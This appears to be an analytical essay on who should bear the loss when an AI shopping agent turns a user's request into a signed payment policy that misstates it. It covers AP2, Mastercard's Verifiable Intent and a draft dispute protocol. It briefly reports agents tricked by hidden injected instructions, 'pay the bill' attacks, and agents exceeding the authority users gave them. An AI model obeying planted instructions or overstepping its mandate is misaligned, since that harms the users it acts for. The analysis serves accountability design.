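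The trusted surface makes it harder for an agent to describe one purchase and obtain a signature for another. It shows the user the constraints but isn't required to show the original request next to them. Our ticket buyer would see a seller, two tickets and a $1,000 limit, all of which look reasonable. To catch the mistake, she would have to remember the stage and notice that the screen didn't mention it.

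The text on the confirmation screen may be yet another version of the request. In one of AP2's example messages to a wallet, the agent sends this text (about buying a rabbit for $150) and the contents of the mandates as separate objects. A wallet would need to check that the two agree, since otherwise the user could read one set of terms and sign another.

Either the user signs the mandate with their own credential, or the agent provider signs it with its own key after obtaining the user's consent. In the second case, the company that translated the request also controls the approval screen and signs the evidence of approval. AP2 requires the provider to keep the key inaccessible to the agent, which guards against a rogue agent but not against an honest mistake in translating the request.

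In Google's tutorial, the cinema agent asks the user for a yes or no before it completes a purchase, then signs the mandates itself with a key stored on the same machine. According to comments in the code, a real system would ask the user to approve on a trusted device. If a developer kept this shortcut, the mandate would look like a record of the user's approval, but the signature would prove only that the agent had used its key.

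### Checking the mandates in a dispute

AP2 sets out a series of checks to run on the mandates and receipts in a dispute. Several of these checks use a *hash*, a short code that is computed from a text and changes if anyone alters the text.

1. Check the Checkout Mandate as the seller should have done. The signatures must link the agent's closed mandate to the open one, the order must satisfy every checkout constraint, and the order's hash must match the one in the mandate.
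2. Recalculate that hash from the order that the seller signed.
3. Confirm that the checkout receipt refers to this exact Checkout Mandate.
4. Check the Payment Mandate, using the order's hash to confirm that it belongs to the same order.
5. Confirm that the payment receipt refers to this exact Payment Mandate.

These steps would catch a seller who altered the order or an agent that swapped in a different mandate. They don't explicitly repeat the spending-limit check that the payment companies should make before any money moves, but an adjudicator with the open Payment Mandate could easily repeat it.

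Purchase B, the two back-row tickets for $360, would pass every check because it complies with the policy, the hashes match and the receipts are genuine. No one compares the constraints with the request, and no one could do so from the mandates alone.

According to AP2, mandates that pass verification can serve as evidence of "what the user, and each role saw". This description is fair, and it is narrower than the claim elsewhere in the same document that the constraints let a verifier confirm that a purchase matches "the User's intent". For purchase B, the evidence would establish that the user saw a rule allowing any seats, but not whether that was what she had asked for.

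The constraints still limit the loss. AP2 makes this argument about an agent that hidden instructions have tricked into choosing badly. The user in purchase B has poor seats, but the agent couldn't have spent $5,000 on them or sent the money to a stranger.

An adjudicator may not see the whole compiled policy. For privacy, the agent reveals only the parts of an open mandate that a seller needs to check the purchase, and the rest stay hidden behind hashes. Suppose the agent had tried to respect the user's wish by listing acceptable ticket codes. The seller's copy would show the code of the tickets sold, but not whether the full list held ten front-row codes or every seat in the arena. That difference is the best available evidence of how the compiler interpreted "close". Even the length of the list can be uncertain, because the trusted surface may add dummy hashes. The agent provider is the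 party most likely to have the complete version.

### The two "mispick" rows

The documentation for AP2 v0.1 included a table of common disputes and the evidence relevant to each. It presented the table as an outline of how liability could be allocated, but the table leaves out who would pay. The table isn't binding, because each payment network sets its own liability rules. Two of its six rows concern an agent that picks the wrong item.

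| Row in AP2's table | What happened | Key evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mispick, approved by user | The agent chose blue shoes instead of red, and the user approved the cart | The signed Cart Mandate, which shows the wrong item |
| Mispick, unapproved by user | The agent bought something that violates the signed Intent Mandate | The mismatch between the Intent Mandate and the cart |

In the first row, the Cart Mandate proves that the user approved blue shoes, but not that blue was wrong, which depends on an earlier request for red. This may not matter if the user accepts responsibility for whatever they approve. It matters a good deal to an auditor measuring how often the agent makes mistakes, because an approved mistake looks the same as a correct purchase in the Cart Mandate.

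In the second row, the signed restatement is the standard for judging the purchase. This works when the restatement is accurate and the agent disobeys it. AP2's example is a purchase over budget, but the sample shopping agent was instructed to leave the budget out of the Intent Mandate. An adjudicator comparing that agent's mandate with the cart would find no budget to check the purchase against. Version 0.2 fixes this for any limit included in the Payment Mandate.

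Neither row covers a purchase that matches an inaccurate restatement of the user's instruction. Suppose the ticket agent had written "two tickets for the concert, up to $1,000", the user had signed it in a hurry, and the agent had made purchase B. The first row doesn't apply because the user never approved a cart, and the second doesn't apply because the purchase matches what she signed. The same signed Intent Mandate is also the key evidence in a third row, "First-Party Misuse", which covers people who make a purchase and later call it fraudulent to get a refund. A user whose agent misunderstood her isn't alleging fraud, but her signature would count against her in much the same way.

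Version 0.1 proposed that the user, the seller or the card issuer should usually be accountable, and the agent only when one of its important decisions proved wrong. Misstating the user's request would seem to be such a decision, but the user would need the conversation to prove it, and the agent provider normally holds the conversation.

### Mastercard's Verifiable Intent

In March 2026, Mastercard announced Verifiable Intent, a format it developed with Google and designed to be compatible with AP2. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), the overview of the draft specification, describes a chain of signed credentials. The card issuer or another credential provider vouches for the user's key, and the user signs with that key to set limits on a purchase and authorise the agent's key. When the agent buys something on its own, it signs the final details with its key. The user's limits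 are valid for between one and 30 days, and the agent's signature is valid for about five minutes.

The overview distinguishes limits that software can enforce from descriptions. Software checks the amount, payee and merchant at purchase. Product name, brand, colour and size are "informational context". If a user asked for red shoes, the credential could therefore include the word "red" without preventing the agent from buying blue ones.

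A description like this is still useful after the purchase. An adjudicator who found "red" in the credential and "blue" on the receipt would have evidence of a mistake, whereas a list of product codes might not show it. But the description would help only if the agent had understood the request. One of Mastercard's examples is "Buy me a racket and some balls under $300 from Tennis Warehouse". The price and the shop translate directly into enforceable limits, but a person or a model must decide how many balls "some" means and whether a child's racket would do.

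In Mastercard's announcement, *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, chief digital officer Fourez (2026) wrote that Verifiable Intent "captures the consumer's specific instructions" and gives everyone a clear audit trail for resolving disputes. The technical overview claims only that it provides evidence that the agent acted within the scope the user delegated. The overview places dispute resolution outside the specification, and it lists constraints, descriptions and final transaction details but does not mention a prompt or a summary of one.

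The two accounts are compatible if "instructions" means the limits that the user approved, but most readers would probably take it to mean what the user told the agent. AP2 v0.1 used almost the same expression when it said that adjudicators would have access to "the specific instructions which led to the purchase", although its mandates held the agent's paraphrase. Fourez also acknowledges that the agent interprets the user's instructions before it acts. An adjudicator cannot check that interpretation from a credential that records only its outcome.

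Outside developers have started to propose additions. In *Verifiable Intent*, a draft submitted to the internet's main standards body, Borthwick and Msebenzi (2026) observe that the existing constraints describe what is bought, by whom, for how much and with which credential. They propose another family of constraints for the circumstances of a purchase, such as whether a venue is open. Users could then set more kinds of limit, but the mandate would still record conditions for software to check, not the user's original request.

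### A mandate that repeats the prompt

The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), the companion shopping protocol in Google's tutorial, requires the compiled record for some purchases. If the seller and the shopping platform both support UCP's AP2 extension, the seller must not complete an order that arrives without a Checkout Mandate. AP2's schemas don't define a field for the user's words, so the seller has no such reason to ask for them.

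In a demonstration from *Agent Authorization*, by the identity-verification company Proof, a shopper types "Find me a 4-season backpacking tent from Summit Co under $500". The resulting credential, modelled on AP2's Intent Mandate, contains that sentence word for word in a field called `prompt_summary`. Other fields give the category as camping gear, the merchant as Summit Co's website and the amount as $500.

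A $200 sleeping bag or a tent unfit for winter would also satisfy those structured fields, though anyone who read the sentence beside them could immediately spot the problem. The name "prompt summary" is unfortunate because a later reader could reasonably assume that the field held the agent's paraphrase. The field is also Proof's own addition to AP2's format, so other companies' software doesn't have to display, check or keep it.

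## The case for letting the compiled policy govern

An adjudicator who has only the mandates must judge a purchase by the compiled policy. A stronger position is that the policy should govern even when a record of the user's words survives. In the ticket example, the user would then have no claim over purchase B, the back-row pair for $360, because the policy allowed any seats. She also could not complain about purchase C, the good seats that the policy blocked because another company was selling them.

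The arguments for this position concern protecting different parties. Some are strong when a seller or a bank makes them but much weaker when the agent provider does.

### The rule that the software applied

The policy is the rule that actually operated, and the seller and payment companies accepted the purchase on its terms. None of their software could apply the word "close", so it seems unfair to fault them for ignoring it.

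That is a fair defence of whoever ran the checks, but not of the policy, because software enforces a bad rule as reliably as a good one, and would have enforced the reversed telecom rule in Yu's tests perfectly. A defender of the policy can reply that auditors need a fixed standard, and that the company can correct a bad rule separately. This works for an airline whose rulebook covers thousands of conversations, but the correction comes too late for someone whose concert was last night.

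A better argument is that the policy gives every reader the same answer. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* reports a test in which two successive versions of the AI model Claude decided the same 99 disputes. They disagreed on 11, and in ten of those the newer version ruled for the platform instead of the consumer. The platform's win rate rose from 86% to 95%. The newer version required more documentary proof from claimants and read ambiguous contract terms in the platform's favour. A spending cap avoids this problem because any model would find that $1,150 exceeds a $1,000 limit.

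Grimmelmann (2019) disputes the premise in *All smart contracts are ambiguous*. A smart contract is a program, usually on a blockchain, that moves digital assets when its conditions are met. Grimmelmann argues that such programs "do not eliminate ambiguity — they hide it", because a program has a fixed meaning only while the people running the computers agree on how its language works. AP2's confusion of dollars and cents is an example. A defender of the compiled policy can reply that a standards group can settle the unit once for everybody, while people must argue about "close" again for every arena. That seems right, provided the log also records which version of the format and the checking software applied.

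Even exact rules have to be applied to facts, and people dispute facts as well as wording. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) tested whether language models could predict disputes on Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events and can challenge how a bet was settled. The models saw only the rules and timestamps of 549 disputed and 549 undisputed events. The wording gave only weak signals, and disputes seemed to come mainly from outside developments, such as conflicting reports and late official confirmation. Polymarket's rules are in English rather than code, and a model's failure to predict disputes doesn't prove that the wording played no part. Still, the result suggests that many disputes would remain even with tighter drafting.

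Nor does consistency make an answer correct: every reader of the ticket policy would approve purchase B.

### Approval and hindsight

The user also approved the policy. Under AP2's principle of "Verifiable Intent, Not Inferred Action", transactions should rest on signed proof rather than on someone's interpretation of a model's output. If users could disown a policy by saying they hadn't read it properly, their signatures would be of little use to anyone.

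But people can approve a policy without understanding it. An approval screen helps them notice what the compiler added much more than what it left out. The ticket buyer could spot the named seller and object, but nothing on the screen would remind her of the stage. Her signature is therefore reasonable evidence that she accepted the seller but poor evidence that she gave up on good seats.

A provider could answer this by displaying her original request beside the constraints. Her approval would then mean more, but the screen she approved would also include her own words, making it harder to argue that only the constraints count.

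Another reason to prefer the policy is that it was written before the purchase, so hindsight can't change it. After a disappointing evening, the buyer may sincerely remember asking for better seats than she did, and if prices halve the week after she buys, she has a motive to look for a breach. Raskin (2017), in *The Law and Legality of Smart Contracts*, compares the parties to a smart contract to Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast, because they commit in advance to terms they may later want to escape. Raskin accepts that the state may refuse to hold people to unconscionable terms.

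But the instruction also predates the purchase, and its text can't change afterwards. Its interpretation can, but the compiler's interpretation isn't more neutral just because it came first. The hindsight argument is a good reason to distrust what a user later says she wanted, but a much weaker reason to ignore a saved copy of what she typed. The ticket buyer also differs from Ulysses, who knew what the ropes were for, because she may not know that her policy lets the agent buy a seat in the back row.

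### Sellers, banks and the wrong account number

A seller has a stronger claim to rely on the policy, because AP2 keeps the user's conversation private and gives the seller a signed mandate to keep as evidence. If that conversation could undo the sale, a careful seller would have to read it first or refuse to deal with agents. Agency law also protects some outsiders who rely on an agent's apparent authority.

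American law on bank transfers deals with a similar conflict. A payment order usually gives the recipient's name and account number, and sometimes the two identify different people. Section 4A-207 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that US states enact as their own law, governs these cases. The table follows New York's version, in the New York State Senate's *Misdescription of Beneficiary*. The last three rows assume that the receiving bank paid by number without knowing of the conflict.

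| Situation | Result |
|---|---|
| The receiving bank doesn't know that the name and number conflict | It may rely on the number, and needn't check whether they match |
| The receiving bank knows of the conflict, or pays the person named | Nobody has rights as the recipient, except a person it paid whom the sender really did owe |
| The sender is itself a bank | The sender must pay its order |
| The sender isn't a bank, and proves that it didn't owe the account holder the money | The sender needn't pay, unless its own bank proves that the sender had notice beforehand that banks might pay by number |
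| The account holder had no right to the money | Whoever bears the loss may recover it from the account holder, as far as the law of mistake and restitution allows |

The rule exists to promote automation, according to LexisNexis (2019), so the receiving bank loses its protection only if it actually knows of the conflict. A bank that negligently fails to notice the conflict is still protected.

The account number is like the compiled policy, since a machine can act on it without interpretation, and the name is like the user's words. A seller who checks a mandate is in much the same position as the receiving bank, so by analogy the seller of the back-row tickets should keep the $360 unless it knew the buyer had asked for something else. Under version 0.1 of AP2, a seller might well have known, because the signed mandate could contain a paraphrase of the request.

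The analogy helps the agent provider much less. Section 4A-207 protects the receiving bank, but it has a separate rule for whether the sender or the sender's own bank bears the loss. Under that rule, the bank bears the loss for an ordinary customer unless it can prove the customer had notice. A bank customer also normally supplies both the name and the number, whereas the ticket buyer supplied only the words, and the provider's compiler produced the policy that conflicted with them.

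### Contracts that exclude everything outside the document

Many commercial contracts contain a whole-agreement clause, also called an entire-agreement or merger clause, which states that the signed document is the complete agreement and replaces whatever the parties said earlier. This keeps a salesperson's remark or an old email from becoming an extra term. An agent provider could similarly have users agree that the approved policy is their complete instruction.

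Such a clause makes the most sense when either party could have added a missing term it cared about. Two companies with lawyers usually can, but the ticket buyer couldn't, even if she noticed the omission, because AP2 has no constraint for distance from a stage.

Companies have successfully agreed to trust machine-readable records before. *The Limits of Code Deference* (Hinkes, 2021) describes the agreements that businesses signed before trading by electronic data interchange, in which computers exchange strictly formatted orders and similar documents. Each side promised not to contest a contract merely because it was electronic. Hinkes finds little evidence that anyone overturned such a promise in court. But the promises covered only how a contract was formed, so a company could still argue that a message misstated what the company meant.

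The DAO, an investment fund made of smart contracts on the Ethereum blockchain, went much further. In 2016 it raised about $150 million from more than 11,000 people. Law360's *Avoiding Smart Contract Conflicts Despite Ambiguity* (2020) quotes its terms, under which the code "controls and sets forth all terms of The DAO Creation" if it conflicts with the website's explanations. Hinkes quotes another passage, under which no other document or communication could add obligations beyond those in the code, and all descriptions were merely educational. Mondaq's *when smart contracts are not so smart* treats these terms as an entire-agreement clause.

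*Law and the Blockchain* (Rodrigues, 2019) recounts how an unknown person used a flaw in The DAO's code to move about $50 million into a private account, and how a technical fix then returned everyone's money. The people who ran Ethereum made this fix by changing the shared ledger. A minority refused and continued with the old ledger, now called Ethereum Classic, so the same code under the same terms produced different outcomes on the two ledgers. Mondaq points out that under the fund's own terms, the "theft" may have been legitimate and the recovery a breach. Grimmelmann uses The DAO as his main example of ambiguity in code.

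The episode is only a partial test of a policy-first rule because the investors' consent was doubtful. Law360 reports that participants agreed to the terms when they signed up, but according to Hinkes they could buy in without clicking to accept anything, and other statements by the fund contradicted its terms. A user who signs a mandate with her fingerprint has given clearer consent. The DAO does show how quickly people may abandon a code-first rule once it produces a result they can't accept.

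Review by experts doesn't remove the risk either. Cohney and Hoffman (2020), in *Transactional Scripts in Contract Stacks*, describe Lockdrop, a carefully audited program to which investors had committed $300 million by July 2019. Someone then found a line that an attacker could have used to lock up the money permanently. The project had promised "downside protection" in its white paper, which would have meant nothing if the code alone set the terms. Cohney and Hoffman say courts should read such code together with the statements around it. When they wrote, there was no body of cases directly addressing what happens when such code fails.

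Hinkes doubts that any clause or code could prevent lawsuits altogether without major legal reform, but thinks these clauses can discourage most suits by making them cost more than the alternatives. Some later funds softened the rule. Members of MetaCartel Ventures, for example, promise not to sue over what the code does, as far as the law allows, but "exceptional" results count as errors and go to an internal dispute process.

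### A protocol that fixes the criteria in advance

The proposed Agent Dispute Resolution Protocol (ADRP; Stone, 2026) applies a similar compromise to disputes between businesses whose agents trade with each other. Stone, who works for the vendor SwarmSync.AI, published the first version in April 2026 as an Internet-Draft, a working document that any individual can submit to the internet's main standards body. That body has not endorsed the September 4 revision. The protocol covers only business-to-business trade within the United States, so the ticket buyer couldn't use it.

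ADRP separates disputes that code can settle from disputes about meaning, because a record of what an agent did can't prove that the result satisfied anyone.

| Decided by | Claims |
|---|---|
| Code | Someone altered the record; the agent exceeded the mandate; its authority had expired or been revoked; the timestamps are inconsistent; outside data contradicts the record |
| Arbitrators | The result fails the agreed criteria; the criteria are missing, vague or contradictory; delivery was late; the result complies but is unfit for its purpose |

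The boundary between code and meaning is hard to draw. Stone's April version listed the claim that an agent exceeded its mandate under "code" in one table and under "meaning" in another, and the September version keeps only the first.

Stone cites a statistic from Kleros, an online arbitration service, to argue that ambiguity causes many disputes. The statistic is weak evidence because the only reference for it is the Kleros homepage.

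Under ADRP, a dispute would run as follows:

1. Before the purchase, the buyer's mandate sets out acceptance criteria. Each one is a text pattern, a required data format, a fixed program or a note that a person must review the result.
2. On delivery, software tests the result against the criteria.
3. The buyer has a limited time to object, usually 72 hours for purchases up to $1,000 and 14 days for larger ones. Silence releases the money to the seller.
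4. A buyer who objects pays a fee of 10% of the price, within set limits. Panels of AI models decide the smaller cases and people decide the larger ones.

The criteria are effectively a compiled policy, and the helper that the protocol requires to convert the buyer's English into checks is a compiler. Stone says that without a workable helper, too few disputes would settle automatically for the protocol to cover its costs on purchases under $10, but leaves the helper's internal workings out of scope. The draft also lists an unsolved problem in two of its three tiers: a confused model or compromised operator can write mandates that the buyer never intended.

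The draft allows a claim that a compliant result was unfit for its purpose. This is an important concession, because it means an agent can meet every criterion and still fail. Purchase B would be a natural example. But the draft isn't clear about what happens to such a claim. One provision sends it to arbitrators, who must judge it against the criteria the result has already met. Another resolves a dispute automatically if every check passes, so the arbitrators might never see the claim.

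In Stone's worked example, a small business's agent books a $250 hotel room in Portland, Maine, instead of Portland, Oregon. The mandate gives the destination only as "Portland" and has no criteria. The arbitrators see the mandate and the agent's recorded reasoning, but nobody produces the original request. They still conclude that the business meant Oregon, and award it $175 and the hotel $75. The business also loses half of its $25 fee, which leaves it $87.50 out of pocket.

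So even under a protocol built around preset criteria, deciding the dispute required asking what the buyer wanted. The award is also hard to reconcile with the argument from reliance, because the hotel loses most of its payment for a booking that matched the mandate it received. The company that ran the buyer's agent pays nothing, since only the two businesses are parties to the dispute.

No one knows yet whether buyers would write usable criteria. Stone developed the draft with a panel of agents. One agent estimated a 25% chance that a typical mandate would have adequate criteria, and another estimated 35–45%. These are guesses, and the draft calls for a 90-day pilot to find out.

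### The incentive to compile loosely

If the policy governs, the agent provider is at fault only when a purchase breaks the policy. Each constraint the compiler drops therefore leaves the provider with fewer ways to be at fault, and under a policy that permitted everything, the provider could never be at fault. Purchase D, the back-row pair for $1,150, breaks the ticket policy but would comply if the compiler had dropped the $1,000 cap.

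A provider that earned a commission on each sale would benefit twice, because a loose policy also blocks fewer purchases. The provider's own software writes the policy, often in seconds, for a user who has no lawyer and may be looking at a phone while standing in a queue.

Some pressures discourage loose policies. A user would probably notice a missing spending cap on the approval screen, and a bank might insist on one. Loose policies also help attackers, as the "pay the bill" attacks on Progent showed, and a provider whose users lose money to fraud won't keep them for long. But these pressures mostly concern money, and no bank will object if a policy leaves out the stage or a quiet room. Whether providers do compile loosely is an open question, because the compiler studies measured errors and obedience rather than commercial motives.

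### When only the user and the agent provider are left

Suppose the seller keeps the $360 for purchase B and the user asks the agent provider to compensate her. The argument from reliance hardly helps the provider, because it can't claim that it had only the policy. It received her words, and its own compiler turned them into the policy. It might still argue that nobody at the company knew of the mismatch, since storing a conversation on a server isn't quite the same as knowing what is wrong with its translation.

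The provider also can't defend itself by showing that the monitor enforced the policy, since her complaint is about the compiler. Her approval still counts against her on anything the screen showed, such as the named seller, and the hindsight argument still protects the provider if she embellishes her request. But neither argument helps the provider much when her saved message asks for seats near the stage.

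The argument from predictability holds up best. A hearing about the meaning of "close" could easily cost more than the tickets, and a provider with millions of users needs a cheap way to handle small claims. The policy works well as a first check, which would settle any case where the agent broke its own rules. Purchase B would pass that check, so the user's actual complaint would remain unresolved.

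The part of section 4A-207 on customers and their own banks is the closest precedent for this dispute, and it favours the user unless the provider gave notice. For a bank, a signed statement that payment may follow the account number is enough notice. An agent provider that borrowed the rule could similarly warn in its sign-up terms that the agent will follow the policy even where it differs from the request. A bank customer can act on such a warning by checking the account number against an invoice, but the ticket buyer could act on hers only if the approval screen showed her request next to the policy and let her put the stage back in.

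## The case for letting the user's words govern

If the user's words governed, the ticket buyer's saved message would decide her claim against the agent provider. The provider would have to answer for purchase B, because she asked for seats close to the main stage and the agent bought seats in the back row. It would also answer for purchase C, the good seats that the policy blocked because the policy named a seller she had never mentioned. The $1,000 cap would still bind the agent, because she wrote that too.

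The instruction is the only record of a purchase that the user wrote. The agent wrote the restatement, and the compiler wrote the policy in the mandate. A defender of the policy can reply that people often adopt someone else's wording, as a client does when she signs a contract her lawyer drafted, but the client can ask her lawyer whether anything is missing. The ticket buyer had only an approval screen, which listed three constraints and did not show that there was a fourth.

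Auditing against the user's words also reveals translation errors. If the policy is the standard, nothing the compiler produces can count as a mistake. Suppose an agent made 1,000 purchases last month, and 40 of them were like purchase B: the policy permitted them, but the users had asked for something else. An auditor who compares purchases with policies will report no translation errors, however many there are, while one who compares purchases with instructions could find all 40. To find cases like purchase C, which the policy blocked, she would have to sample instructions, because blocked purchases don't appear in the list of purchases.

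A provider could use the compiled policy to settle disputes and the user's words only for quality control. That would work for a conscientious company, but one that owes nothing for translation errors has much less reason to pay people to look for them.

### Who pays for a bad translation

The provider controls the compiler and is the only party that can do much about its mistakes. It chose the model, wrote the model's prompt and can test it. It can see the same mistake across thousands of requests, and one correction protects every later user. The ticket buyer can only word her next request more carefully, which won't help if the format has no field for what she wants.

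Making the provider pay would also reverse its incentive to compile loosely. Any wish it dropped could lead to a claim, so it would have a reason to ask the user about that wish before buying anything. The seller could keep its $360 while the provider compensated the user.

Ordinary intuitions about cause support letting the user's words govern when the agent has room to choose. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants read about harm involving a user and an AI system. They judged the user to be more of a cause when the AI had little agency, and the AI to be more of a cause when its agency was medium or high. An agent that interprets "close to the main stage" has more agency than one told to buy two particular seats. However, participants compared the user with the AI, not with the company behind it,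 and their judgments about cause don't establish who should pay for the harm.

The rule has drawbacks. A provider that must pay for every misreading may raise its prices, or ask so many questions that the agent no longer saves time. Some users might write vaguely on purpose so that they can demand refunds later. A buyer who regretted the price could claim that the fifth row was never "close". An adjudicator can discourage such claims by faulting the provider only for purchases that no sensible reading of the words allows.

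### Three rules that prefer the original

Other fields have rules for a derived text that differs from its source. Congress passes laws as separate acts, which the government publishes in the Statutes at Large. The United States Code rearranges the general and permanent laws by subject. Under section 204 of Title 1, the Code's text is *prima facie* evidence of the law, so readers may presume it is correct until someone shows otherwise. But according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *The United States Code*, Congress has enacted 27 of the Code's titles as laws in their own right. The text of those titles has the same standing as the Statutes at Large.

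In *Stephan v. United States* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the rule to a man sentenced to death for treason. Stephan sought a direct appeal to the Court under a section still printed in the 1940 edition of the Code, although Congress had abolished that right of appeal in 1911. The Court refused, holding that the section's presence in the Code did not matter because the Code "cannot prevail over the Statutes at Large when the two are inconsistent". The rule can be hard on someone who trusts the derived text, and a seller who trusts a mandate is in the same position.

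People still need the U.S. Code for everyday use. Congress has amended one section of the Social Security Act more than 40 times since 1982, and few readers could piece together the current text from the separate acts. A compiled policy can likewise be used for every routine check, with the user's words governing only when someone shows that the two differ.

The policy's defenders can cite the 27 enacted titles in reply. Congress can make a derived text authoritative by adopting it, and a user arguably does the same when she approves a policy. But the procedures are very different. A House office prepares each title as a restatement that must conform to what Congress originally intended, and Congress then passes it and repeals the old laws. The ticket buyer approves her policy in seconds, on a screen that needn't show her original request.

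HL7, which sets standards for health data, has a format for exchanging clinical documents called the *Clinical Document Architecture*. Each section can hold both a narrative for people to read and coded entries for software to process, so the two stay in the same document. The sender must put the narrative that the clinician attests to in a text field, even if the codes repeat it, but doesn't have to code everything in it. The recipient must be able to display the narrative but needn't interpret all the codes. A document may also contain material for machines that nobody has attested to.

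In an example from HL7's *Narrative Block*, a coded entry points back to the word "Asthma" in a sentence about a history of the disease. HL7 also requires a way to describe how the codes came from the narrative, such as by a human coder or language-processing software. It accepts that software can't catch every mistake. For example, only a human reader will notice if a physician mentions a diagnosis from an outside source but the document still lists the usual informant.

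Under HL7, the clinician vouches for the note's prose, though HL7 doesn't state which text would win a lawsuit. Under AP2, the user instead signs the constraints, and the mandate has no field for her words. The parallel is imperfect because a clinician writes for colleagues who will rely on the note, and probably takes more care than someone typing a request to an agent.

Courts can also correct a written contract that misrecords what the parties agreed. American lawyers call this reformation, and English lawyers call it rectification. If two companies agree on a price of $10,000 and a typist leaves off a zero, a court can restore the zero and enforce the real agreement. Section 155 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law, allows this when both parties were mistaken about the document's contents or effect. A party who failed to read the document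 carefully can usually still ask for the correction.

The limits on reformation would suit the ticket dispute. Courts require clear and convincing evidence of the earlier agreement, so the buyer would need more than memory, such as a saved instruction. Courts also protect outsiders who relied on the document in good faith, so the seller would keep its money. The comparison assumes that the provider, by accepting the buyer's request, agreed to look for seats near the stage, which a provider might well dispute.

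### How far readers agree about an instruction

A compiled policy is already an interpretation of the user's words. The compiler had to decide what to do about "close", and it did so in seconds, possibly without recording any reasons. The main objection to a words-first rule is that words must be interpreted and interpreters disagree. Choosing the policy settles that disagreement by making the compiler's interpretation final, which makes sense only if later interpreters would do no better.

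Human readers agree only moderately on how far an agent may go. In *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), three computer-science students read 156 scenarios, each with an instruction, some context and a proposed action, and decided whether the agent should act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. All three agreed on 79 scenarios, two agreed on another 70, and the remaining seven had no majority. On the simpler question of whether the agent should act at all, their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.543, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

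In each of twelve pairs of scenarios, the agent took the same action, but the user had asked for it in only one of the two. In one pair, the agent moves a meeting to 3 PM after the user asks it either to do so or only to report any clashes in the next day's calendar. When the user hadn't asked for the action, a majority of the students still wanted the agent to take it in 8 of the 12 cases. This result overstates how much people disagree about what an instruction means, because the students were judging what the agent should do. Someone can know that the user asked only for a report and still think a helpful agent would move the meeting.

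Agreement is much higher on more obvious cases. In *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026), annotators decided whether each action by a computer-using agent served the user's task. The off-task actions included obeying malicious instructions. The annotators' agreement was 0.84 on Fleiss' kappa, a similar scale. Their guidelines asked them to avoid the label "ambiguous" if possible.

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) reports that a human judge and an AI judge agreed in 97 of 100 cases on whether an agent had exceeded its authority. The benchmark had already specified what overstepping would look like in each task, which made the judging easier. In one of the three disagreements, a user wanted her AI agent to send a booking agent the dates of her shows. The AI agent added the venue, city, ticket tier and a short memo. The human judge thought this went beyond "dates", but the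 AI judge considered it harmless context.

An adjudicator doesn't have to settle such borderline cases to decide purchase B, since the back row isn't close to the stage on any reading. An auditor who wants an error rate has a harder job. Suppose her readers find all 40 bad purchases in the earlier example but also wrongly fault 3% of the 960 good ones. They would report about 69 errors instead of 40. Having someone else reread the flagged purchases would remove many of the false alarms with little extra work.

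Readers can't rely on their own confidence to identify the clear cases. *False Consensus Bias in Contract Interpretation*, by Solan, Rosenblatt and Osherson, reports experiments in which laypeople and judges overestimated how many others shared their reading of contract language. An adjudicator who feels certain about what "close" means should still ask a few other people.

### Language models as interpreters

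No provider will hire a panel of people for every dispute over a $360 purchase, so language models would probably do most of the reading. The older evidence about them is discouraging. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, on 500 questions drawn from real cases about which side should win. The models sometimes changed their answer to an identical question, even at the setting that makes their output as predictable as possible.

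Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, tested whether rewording a question changes a model's verdict. They put 138 insurance scenarios, such as whether a GPS unit counts as a car "accessory", to 15 models, wording each question in nine ways. One version reversed the order of "yes or no", and another asked whether the model disagreed that the customer was not covered. The verdict stayed the same across all nine versions in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario. At best, with a cut-off tuned to the human answers, GPT-4 matched the majority of human readers on 83% of scenarios, while always answering "covered" would have matched them on 61%.

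Purushothama and colleagues mostly chose models with little training beyond the basic stages, so those figures are a poor guide to current models. Newer models do much better when written rules determine the answer. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested models on 58 construction-insurance scenarios. With the same prompt, GPT-5.4 missed two in March 2026 and none in April. Two Anthropic models also got every scenario right in April. Another OpenAI model was no longer available by then, so the researchers couldn't repeat its test. An adjudicator whose model had been withdrawn might likewise be unable to reproduce the verdict for an appeal.

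Models are also still sensitive to wording. Pochampally gave ten recent models the same decisions in five equivalent formats. Changing the format shifted how often the steadiest model chose to act by up to 4.2 percentage points, and the least steady by up to 52.5. When a written policy settled the answer, three of the ten models were right at least 97.3% of the time. This supports the claim that exact rules give predictable results, although predictability doesn't help a user whose rule is wrong.

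In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) tested interpreters against a known answer. They took three real contracts, hid one clause in each, and described a dispute that the hidden clause would have settled. Readers saw the rest of the contract and picked one of four answers, so guessing would score 25%. The 465 laypeople were right 55% of the time, the 48 lawyers and judges about 59%, and six AI models 88%. The models scored 87% on another 119 contracts.

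Much of that success came from knowing what such deals usually look like. On the 119 contracts, the models were right 93.6% of the time when the hidden clause followed the usual practice, but only 59.8% when it did not. A user's instruction has far less surrounding text than a contract, so a model would have to rely even more on what people usually want. It would correctly guess that most fans want to be near the stage, but it might do worse for a fan who dislikes crowds and has only hinted that he would prefer the back.

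Models also resemble one another, which can make a disputed reading look settled. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners and 26 models graded the same 15 answers to Thai bar-exam questions. On points the grading rules did not cover, one examiner disagreed with the other two, and none of the 26 models reproduced that examiner's view. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) raises a related concern that judges who ask a model for a word's ordinary meaning assume the word has one correct meaning.

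A shared reading can also favour one side. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, asked 26 models for the legally reasonable amount of 25 things. They asked about half of a group of 500 people the same questions, and asked the others for the ideal amount. The models' answers broadly tracked the human ones but varied less, and several leaned towards companies or the government. The table gives the median answers to four questions.

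| Question | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Share of profits a carmaker spends on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
| Length of a ban on working for a competitor | 6 months | 12 months |
| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
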